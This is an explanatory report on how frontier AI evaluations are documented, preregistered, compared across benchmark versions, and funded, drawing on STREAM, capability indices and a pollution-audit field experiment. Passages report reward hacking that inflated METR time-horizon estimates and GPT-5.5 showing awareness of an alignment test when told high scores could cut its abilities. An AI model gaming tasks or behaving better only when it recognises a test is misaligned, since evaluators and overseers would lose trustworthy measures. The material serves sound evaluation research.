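The Evaluation Cards database distinguishes between benchmarks that share a name. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" to its accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500, in a collection by the company Artificial Analysis. Readers can therefore avoid comparing it with a score on another version.

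### What the schemes found

Reed and his co-authors, who had all worked on STREAM, applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they could apply, 16 were at least partly met by one or more tests, and the other seven were met by none. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in Google's report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in Anthropic's at least partly met 11 of 23. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or specific results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

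Before finalising their assessment, Reed and colleagues invited each company to dispute it. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. All three reports predate STREAM, so the study can't show whether developers have improved since.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. No report stated when its findings would expire. Many of the 20 were developers' technical papers rather than audits, which may partly explain why they disclosed so little about the evaluators. But the reports in the sample from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes also all scored zero on integrity.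 Of 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks, only eight called for disclosure on integrity and only two for disclosure on access.

Ghosh and colleagues covered far more material in much less depth, with 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of their paper) across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the scheme covers. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained an average of 16.6%.

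These figures may overstate how much developers leave out, because the software relies largely on structured records and could miss a setting mentioned only in the text of a system card. The finding that results are rarely repeated is harder to dismiss. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the scheme's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of those differences may mean little, but a reader with only one source can't tell whether another organisation's score would differ.

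### Plans and unreported runs

A developer can complete a form for every test it publishes and still mislead readers by leaving out other tests. The developer in the earlier example ran 20 tests and reported only the 10 favourable ones.

Registering the tests in advance would reveal any that a report leaves out. The developer can also register how it will interpret each result. In a sample entry that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for STREAM, a developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. If the model then scores 63%, the developer can still change its interpretation, for example by raising the threshold to 65%, but it has to do so openly.

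It is difficult to prove that registration came before testing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template in which researchers confirm that they haven't started collecting data, but acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee they are telling the truth. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a solution for outsiders. The researchers tried their protocol on 14 existing models, registered it on 25 March 2026 with a rule for which future models would count, and then ran it on six models released later, which they could hardly have tuned it to without access. A developer has working versions of its next model long before release, so it would have to register before it had a version worth testing, and readers would have to trust its account of when that was.

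Some evaluation plans are too sensitive to publish. A developer can instead publish a hash of the plan, which is a short code computed from the file, and show the file to a trusted outsider later. If the developer has changed even one word, the outsider will get a different hash. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used this method for its predictions, prompts, pass criteria and marking scripts. The researchers give any later version of the plan its own hash and flag the change in the results. Their software also stops if the model that answers isn't the one named in the plan.

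A hash proves only that the file is unchanged. A developer could hash ten different plans and reveal whichever suited the results, so it should publish the hashes in a numbered list and eventually account for all of them. It should also add random text to each file before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess a very short plan by hashing likely versions until one matched. *Hashmarks* (2023) applied hashing to the answers of sensitive tests, so that testers could check a model's answer without seeing the correct one. Short answers are open to the same guessing, and the paper acknowledges that the balance between checking knowledge and protecting it remains imperfect.

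Repeating a test also makes it possible to select which results to report. Suppose each run has a 5% chance of showing an improvement that isn't real. Over ten independent runs, the chance of at least one false improvement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking claims made for AI research agents, sets a limit on the total chance of such errors in advance and counts every audit against it, including unfinished ones. If a 5% limit were divided equally among ten audits, each would have to meet a 0.5% standard.

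In tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer can make its model look safer by reporting only the lowest score. STREAM therefore requires reports to state the number of runs, and McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative results in most cases. A developer could go further and list every run it started, with a reason for each one it abandoned. This would take little extra work, since its software probably logs the runs anyway.

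### Results before and after safeguards

A model that scores 10% on a dangerous test may not know the answers, or it may know them and refuse to give them. The difference becomes important as soon as somebody finds a way around the safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should always publish results both before and after they apply safeguards. They demonstrated the idea on four models that are now old:

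| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o looks no worse than o1 if only knowledge is measured. On compliance alone, o1 looks much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although an attacker who succeeded against o1 would get a more knowledgeable assistant. The demonstration is approximate because Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they estimated knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal.

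A developer that tests a version of its model trained not to refuse can still underestimate the model, because that training may damage its skills. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. The higher of the two scores is therefore the better guide to what a model can do.

### A model change notice

STREAM requires a report to mention departures from the method that a benchmark's designer recommends, but none of its criteria covers changes since the developer's own last report. A short change notice could fill that gap. Suppose a developer has a test of how safely its models respond to dangerous requests, and the headline score is the plain average of the categories. For version 4, it merges two categories and drops a third. ISED suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such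 as government institutes, and for developers. The last column of this fictional notice uses the first two:

| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Dangerous Requests Test, version 3 to version 4 | Public |
| Date | Decided 4 May 2026, before any test of Model B; in use from 1 June 2026 | Public |
| Old definitions | Biological weapons: help to make or spread a pathogen (150 prompts). Chemical weapons: help to make or use a toxic agent (50). Fraud: help to deceive people for money (100) | Public |
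| New definitions | Chemical and biological weapons: either kind of help (the same 200 prompts). Fraud: removed | Public |
| Reason for merger | Many prompts fitted both categories | Public |
| Reason for removal | Experts disagreed about the safe response to 31 of the 100 fraud prompts | Public |
| Unchanged | Hacking (200 prompts), self-harm (100), harness, marking of answers | Public |
| Model A, version 3 | Biological 96%, chemical 88%, hacking 85%, self-harm 91%, fraud 70%; headline 86.0% | Public |
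| Model A, version 4 | Chemical and biological 94%, hacking 85%, self-harm 91%; headline 90.0% | Public |
| Hashes of both prompt files | Two codes | Public |
| Prompts, answers and marking guide | Complete files for both versions | Trusted body only |
| Methods that defeated the safeguards | Full description | Trusted body only |

The new version raises Model A's headline score by four points without any change in its answers. The merger alone lowers the score by one point, to 85.0%, and removing fraud then raises it by five. If Model B scores 91.0% on version 4, its like-for-like gain over Model A is one point, not five. The standard error of each headline score on version 4 is about 1.4 points, so that gain could be due to chance. The developer can produce all of these figures from stored answers, without running Model A again.

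A sceptical reader will notice that the developer removed fraud, Model A's worst category. The stated reason may be genuine, but it applies to only 31 of the 100 fraud prompts. The developer could address the reader's suspicion by running Model B on the other 69 and publishing both models' scores on those prompts.

### Costs, unused forms and empty compliance

Staufer and colleagues accept that completing a thorough reporting form may be a burden for small organisations and in urgent evaluations. SecureBio had four days to assess GPT-6 Astra and would have had little time to spare for one. McCaslin and colleagues say they designed STREAM to require little work beyond a rigorous evaluation. Many criteria took only a few sentences in their sample entries, and they supply a three-page template that might save time.

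The reply is convincing for facts the evaluator already has, such as the number of questions. A comparison with human experts or a second run without safeguards is a new experiment, which takes substantial work even with a template. STREAM lets a developer explain why it has no human comparison, and accepts cost as a reason. This reduces the burden on the developer, but the reader still doesn't get the comparison. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate scheme despite its name, calls for studies that measure both the effort of reporting and how well readers understand the result. Such studies could show which fields are worth the effort.

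Ghosh and colleagues object that documentation like this, which evaluators must fill in by hand, has not been widely adopted, so their software collects existing information instead. The software can't recover a setting that nobody recorded, but the cards can show readers what is missing. The cards deliberately include no grades or rankings. The people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed generally liked them, and one called the time saved "huge". That is encouraging about readers, but it doesn't show that developers will disclose the missing information.

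The most serious objection is that a developer can complete a form perfectly and still make an unsound claim. McCaslin and colleagues agree and warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. They argue that outsiders can at least find the flaw in a full report, such as a weapons test that measures only general microbiology. ISED adds that templates need some flexibility because rigid ones may encourage gaming.

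Disclosure gives less protection against a developer that leaves something out or lies. Several STREAM requirements apply only in certain cases, such as when a developer has altered a benchmark's scoring, and McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders often can't tell when an entry is missing. Staufer and colleagues point out that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and occasional legal action to deal with false reports. If details are too sensitive to publish, STREAM lets the developer show them to an independent party, which then publicly confirms what it has seen. That party could also catch an undisclosed change if it kept the files from the previous test and compared them with the new ones.

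## Shared standards and ways to link old and new tests

Even if every developer published good change notices, each could still test its models in its own way, so several groups have proposed standards that all developers and evaluators would share. A standard can cover the test (the items and the scoring), the procedure (how testers choose, run and check a test) or the report (what they publish about it).

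STREAM standardises only the report, so two developers could both earn full credit with entirely different biology tests. A standard procedure goes further, but testers who follow the same elicitation instructions may still use different prompts and tools. Readers can compare scores directly only if the testers use the same test under the same conditions.

### Joint reports and shared private tests

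Developers have often used the same test under different conditions. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems for several models, while Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for the Claude 4 models. Anthropic also dropped a planning tool after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it turned reasoning on for Claude Opus 4.6 after apparently leaving it off for Opus 4.5. It averaged results over 5 attempts for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7.

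Some of these differences matter more than others. Averaging over 25 attempts makes a score more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. Reasoning and majority voting can both raise a score. In majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and the tester grades only its most common answer. On the AIME mathematics competition, OpenAI used 64 answers per question for o1 and 8 for o3.

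One proposal is for developers to agree on a method for each open benchmark and publish a jointly signed report with results for current and retired models. Retired models would be tested again whenever the method changed, which would make scores comparable across years. Developers would have to keep old models working after they stop selling them, but only for occasional tests.

In a more ambitious, long-term version of the same proposal, outside organisations would run every benchmark that a developer reports at a launch. The developer would provide the model at least a week before release, and the organisation would commit in advance to publishing the results. A developer that preferred its own harness could have a second run with it, and readers would see both scores. The developer would still choose the benchmarks, so it could leave out those on which its model does badly. An agreed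 minimum list would prevent the most obvious omissions.

Developers could also give their private tests to these organisations, which would run them on rival models and publish only the scores. Tests now used on only one company's models could then compare models across the industry. But questions sent through an ordinary API would pass through the rival's servers, so the organisation would need a setup like the one in Google's pilot, where Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts. The company that wrote the test would also have an advantage, since it could have used the questions while developing its own model. The scores would therefore be better for comparing the other companies' models with one another.

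### Guidance from OpenAI and from government institutes

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to state what kind of claim a test supports, because different claims need different harnesses. To measure what a model can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest harness a capable user would reasonably use. To test safeguards, they should attack as strongly as the relevant adversary could. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either a shared harness or a small set chosen beforehand.

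The token budget can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI cites AISI's tests of simulated attacks on computer networks, in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, and the playbook recommends describing such a result as a lower bound. Two evaluators who follow this advice could still publish very different scores for the same model if one can afford a higher token limit.

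The playbook also asks evaluators to check for problems that distort scores, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted successes that came from reward hacking.

OpenAI suggests its open-source harness, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. Anyone can inspect it, but OpenAI's models may be better adapted to it than other developers' models are. Evaluators could reduce this bias by running every model with harnesses from two or three developers, which the playbook's advice allows.

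The second document came out in July, when a network of government institutes met in Seoul. Its members come from nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members hope that agreeing on methods will make evaluations more comparable.

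*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators always use the same marking criteria for all the models they compare. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on their purpose, since a prompt that suits one model may lead testers to underestimate another.

The document recommends numbering each version of a test. The first number changes for a significant redesign, the second for an addition or adjustment, and the third for a bug fix. Readers could then trace a score to the exact version that produced it, but they couldn't tell from the numbers how much a change affected scores. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath, for example, raised scores considerably. Epoch called the corrected test version 2, but another evaluator could have classed the same corrections as bug fixes and changed only the last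 number.

Evaluators should also avoid adjusting prompts on the same questions used for the final score. The network's document suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and 20–30% for the final score, but describes this as a rule of thumb that larger tests need not follow. On a 100-question test, an evaluator might keep only 25 questions for the final score, and a score of 80% on those would have a standard error of 8 percentage points. Two evaluators who split the test separately would also report scores on mostly different questions. To make their results comparable, they would have to use the same split as well as the same test.

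| | OpenAI's playbook | The network's document |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | A developer whose models evaluators test | Government institutes |
| Main subject | Tests of capabilities and safeguards, especially for agents | Existing tests of language models with automatic marking |
| What it leaves out | Tests of misalignment and other tendencies | Agents, safeguards, tendencies and studies of human users |
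| Comparing developers | Same tasks, scoring and budget, with fixed harnesses | Same marking; prompts may differ |
| Comparing years | Evaluators report changes to the harness | Evaluators number versions and keep full records |

The playbook is more useful for current models, which developers increasingly deploy as agents. The network's members plan to cover agents next. For comparisons across years, both documents mostly help readers see that a test has changed. OpenAI praises METR for retesting models after enlarging its task collection and moving to new software, but the playbook doesn't require other evaluators to do the same. Neither document names a benchmark that every developer must run, as the joint report would.

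### One scale from many benchmarks

Shared procedures can't make existing results comparable. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses statistics to put models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The index includes 37 benchmarks, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026).

The method extends Rasch's model from single questions to whole benchmarks. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as:

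score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose that s is 1 for two benchmarks and that three models have these scores:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
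| Model B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model C | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

The abilities follow from the scores in four steps:

1. Set Model A's ability to 0 as a starting point. Because A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is also 0.
2. Model B's 88% on the easy benchmark gives it an ability of about 2.
3. Model B's 27% on the hard benchmark means that the benchmark is about one unit above B's ability, at 3.
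4. Model C's 73% on the hard benchmark puts C one unit above that, at 4.

Model C is therefore four units above Model A, although they never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, so an index could start at 100 and count each unit as 10 points, which would give the three models 100, 120 and 140. With many models and benchmarks, software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores.

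Model B is the only link between A and C, so any error in B's scores affects the distance between them. Suppose someone later tests Model D, which scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 73% on the hard one. D's results imply that the hard benchmark's difficulty is about 1.9, not 3. If the new estimate weights B and D equally, the difficulty becomes about 2.5. Model C then falls from 140 to about 135 and Model B from 120 to about 117, although nobody has retested either.

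Re-estimating an index can therefore change past scores even if every original result was correct. Adding benchmarks or correcting questions can also change them. Readers should only compare scores from the same edition of the index, and publishers should keep old editions available.

The method also makes some strong assumptions. It describes each model with a single ability score, so a model excellent at coding and poor at biology may get the same score as one fairly good at both. It also assumes that each benchmark is equally hard for every model, so that differences in scores on it reflect only differences in ability. If newer models have seen the answers in training or were tested with a better harness, the index will overstate their ability.

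Equal distances on the index may not represent equal amounts of progress either. If a model gains 10 points in each of two years, and someone stretches the top of the scale so that the second gain counts as 20, the pace of progress appears to double. Changing the scale's starting point or the size of every point would not have this effect. The S-shaped curve in the formula is one reasonable way to space the scores, but a different curve could give a different estimate of acceleration.

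### Why the estimate for Anthropic rose from 1.7 to 1.9

Anthropic has its own version of the index, which Todd thinks probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks. The company uses it to estimate how much faster its models are improving. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives an invented example in which the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, so progress is twice as fast.

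Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026). The model's system card put the acceleration in progress at 1.7. On 5 November, METR's report on Anthropic put it at 1.9, comparing progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate. METR explained the difference by saying it had included new models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

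The two figures alone don't show that progress sped up further within a month. On Thomas's imaginary index, the estimates correspond to rises of 25.5 and 28.5 points a year, and one or two strong new models could easily account for the 3-point difference. METR's 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, also includes the earlier estimate. METR explained what it had added, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation without the scores of the unreleased models.

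The choice of models has affected earlier estimates too. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, pointed out that Claude Opus 4.7 had stayed on the old, linear trend. They suspected that Mythos was above the trend partly because Anthropic had begun building a larger class of model, which would be a one-time gain. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out. METR was also confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, which makes a simple explanation based on size less likely.

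Inconsistent dating could also distort the trend. Developers finish training a model some time before they release it, and an unreleased model has only the earlier date. If an analyst dated public models by release and internal models by the end of training, the internal models would appear too early on the chart and recent progress would look too fast. Using the end of training for every model would avoid this.

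The estimate also depends on the comparison period. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to past results on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. If progress was already speeding up gradually before October 2025, a single before-and-after ratio will depend on where the analyst puts the dividing line.

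These choices matter because Anthropic uses a similar number to judge risk. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company's measures didn't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. METR's 1.9 is close to a doubling but includes all causes. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the 0.9 increase over the old rate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4. The index therefore can't establish whether AI has doubled the pace. METR also relied on other evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

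### The case against fixed tests

One objection to shared standards is that a fixed test soon becomes useless. Models reach the maximum score, the questions leak into training data, and developers optimise for a test when they know everyone will compare the results. A joint report could make this worse by making a few benchmarks more commercially important.

METR designed its time horizon partly to avoid the first problem. Second Thoughts describes how METR combined three sets of tasks, which ranged from single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours. The human times that METR uses as its scale don't change when someone tests another AI model, unlike the difficulties in Epoch's index.

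But this scale has an upper limit too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy." METR can add longer tasks, but it then has to either pay experts to spend days on each one or estimate how long the tasks would take them.

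One way to answer the objection is to keep a stable core of questions and replace the rest. Suppose a test has 400 questions and its owner replaces 300 of them every year. The other 100 link one year's results to the next, as NAEP's repeated questions do, while the new ones keep the test difficult. The weakness of this design is low precision, since a 5-point gain on 100 core questions could easily be due to chance.

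The core will also become outdated. The owner could replace part of it each year, so that consecutive versions share some questions even when the first and last share none. Each link between versions then adds error to longer comparisons. If each yearly link has an independent standard error of 3 points, a comparison across four links has a standard error of √4 × 3, or 6 points.

The test's owner can also use the changing questions to detect leaked answers. Suppose an old model, trained before the core was published, scores 60% on the core and 55% on new questions, while a newer model scores 85% and 70%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 15, and leaked answers are a likely reason. The newer model may instead have improved more at the skills the core tests, so the owner should write new questions that closely match the core ones.

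Keeping questions private protects them better against leaks, and the network's document recommends it for questions, answers or both. But scores can still reach the maximum, and a developer can still train its model on similar questions. Private questions also hide mistakes, as happened with FrontierMath. A private test therefore needs reviewers who can see the questions and don't work for any of the companies it ranks.

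The most reliable way to replace a test is to run the old and new versions side by side. Doing this for several model releases is better than doing it for one, because it shows whether the two versions' scores are related in the same way for different models. Developers should start the overlap before scores on the old test get close to 100%. On the scale that Epoch's method uses, one more correct answer on a 100-question test moves a model about 17 times as far when it raises the score from 98% to 99% as it does near 50%, so a lucky guess could distort the link between the two tests.

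These replies answer the objection reasonably well for automated tests, where an extra run is fairly cheap, but they don't prevent developers from optimising for the tests. A developer that expects everyone to compare scores on coding tests will work on whatever those tests reward, even if it never sees a question. Using many benchmarks makes this harder, but an index that combines them still gives developers an incentive to improve whichever skills the benchmarks have in common.

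### Skills and harms without a common scale

Most benchmarks have answers that a program can mark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this favours clear-cut tasks over messy, real work. He says the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His critique uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable detail, so it doesn't directly contradict the 1.9 estimate. But METR also warned that Anthropic's index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

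Lee says such tests miss, for example, that people at work often have to decide what needs doing, deal with others and change their goals, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive in their work. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. They came from informal polls, and a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. No formula converts a self-reported 12-fold gain into points on an index.

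Safeguards are hard to place on a scale because their strength depends on the attacker. An evaluator could ask the same team to attack the old and new safeguards with equal time and money. But the team will have learned from the first attempt, so half of its members should start with the new safeguards.

A different problem with tests of a model's behaviour is that the model may recognise them. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI notes that its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness of an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the samples without that threat. If a newer model recognises a test more often than an older one did, it may behave better only during the test. The two results would then not show which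 model behaves better in ordinary use, even if the items, conditions and scoring were identical.

Some harms depend on how people respond to a model. To measure whether a model would help someone carry out a dangerous task, researchers usually give one group the model and another an ordinary tool such as an internet search. The result is the difference between the groups, which will shrink if search engines improve, even if the model is just as helpful as before. Persuasion tests have a similar problem, because people who have spent years talking to chatbots may react differently from those who had never used one, and researchers can't run a bridge study with the public as it was in 2023.

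## Who should pay evaluators and enforce the rules

Shared tests and bridge runs cost money, and whoever provides it usually gets some say over the work. The money can come from the developer under test, from donors, from a fund that several developers pay into, or from taxpayers:

| Source of money | Who selects the evaluator | Who can end the work | Who sets its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | The developer | The developer, by not renewing the contract | The two sides, by negotiation |
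| Philanthropy | Donors decide whom to support | Donors, by ending a grant | Mostly the evaluator |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's administrator | The administrator, or members that stop paying | The administrator and the evaluator |
| Public money | A government agency | The government or legislature | The agency, within its legal powers |

Whoever pays, the developer still controls access to its unreleased models, unless the law gives evaluators a right to it.

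Public funding separates evaluators from developers most clearly, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, doubt that governments could do most of the auditing. Agencies struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace. Brundage and colleagues also worry about concentrating power over AI in one institution. They propose that private organisations carry out the audits while governments set minimum standards and punish negligence.

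### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a pooled fund. They think direct fees create conflicts of interest and philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to replace those fees. Each leading company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

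Contributions based on capital spending would grow automatically with investment. But a developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending, so it could pay very little however capable its models are. A levy on all computing spending, including rentals, would avoid this problem.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with input from industry and civil society, and select and pay the assessors. Assessors would need good internal security and a record of finding flaws in models. The fund would also approve evaluation methods, give assessors a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies that retaliate. Koivula and Tlaie don't explain how the fund would match assessors to companies.

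They would also require assessors to move to a different company after a set period. This reduces the risk that an assessor becomes too close to one developer, but if the new assessor uses different methods, results from before and after the change could be hard to compare. The fund could have the old and new assessors test the same model in the handover year, as a bridge run.

Koivula and Tlaie's main cautionary example is the collapse of the American company Enron in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie say Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

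A pooled fund would not have prevented this by itself, because Andersen could still have sold consulting to Enron even if the fund had paid for the audit. In AI, the closest parallel is a firm like Accenture, whose staff evaluate a developer with which the firm has other business. The fund would also need to restrict what assessors can sell. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

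Brundage and colleagues draw a different lesson from Enron, that auditors are vulnerable when a few large clients provide most of their income. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened once one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Evaluators would find it hard to stay below this limit because there are so few frontier AI developers. An evaluator with six developers as its only clients, each paying equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each.

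### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Enron shows that an auditor's incentives can lead to serious audit failures, but not how much they distort ordinary audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured this distortion in a field experiment in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

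But the plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors probably often skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left 240 under the existing system and made four changes for the other 233:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
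2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these "back-checks" took place within ten days of the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

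The existing system produced unreliable reports. Its auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and most of their readings fell just below it. When the engineering colleges measured the same plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the existing system, compared with about 5% under the new one.

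Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Actual pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much the readings vary), mainly at the dirtiest plants. These plants had reason to expect punishment if auditors reported their emissions accurately. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants.

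Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks are weak if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment is of little use if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an audit.

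### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's existing system had certification, rotation and penalties, which are among the main safeguards people now propose for AI evaluators. It failed anyway, so a law that adopts these safeguards but lets developers choose and pay their evaluators could fail in the same way.

Back-checks could work for AI too, with a second evaluator repeating a random fifth of all assessments. If an evaluator had slanted five assessments, the rechecks would have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of catching at least one, assuming that a recheck always reveals the slant. Repeating a test is in one way easier for AI than for pollution, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, while a plant's emissions can change between visits.

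The greatest difference from AI evaluation is that pollution has an agreed measure. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and both groups of testers used the same equipment and procedures. By contrast, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. Two evaluators could disagree that much without either being dishonest.

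Paying AI evaluators for accuracy could do harm because they would earn more by agreeing with whoever rechecked their work. That would discourage unusual methods that might find new problems. Rechecking is better suited to questions with a clear answer, such as whether the evaluator tested the stated version of the model and applied its own scoring rule.

Repeating an evaluator's tests wouldn't catch everything. The auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, while critics of AI evaluation worry more about what evaluators leave out. If a developer persuades an evaluator not to test for deception, a second evaluator who repeats the same tests will find nothing wrong.

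Random assignment would be harder too. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only two evaluators can test a model's biology skills properly, choosing between them at random gives little protection, particularly if both hope to work with the developer again.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues concentrate on how much confidence an audit can justify. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, with extensive and secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

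| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor can find | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some internal information | Obvious dangers and gaps, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Several months; internal documents, staff interviews and deeper access to models | Careless practice and selective reporting in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
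| 3 | Several years; all models and decisions | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; also checks of hardware and tamper-evident records | Deliberate, well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

They describe the costs as very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but in January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits.

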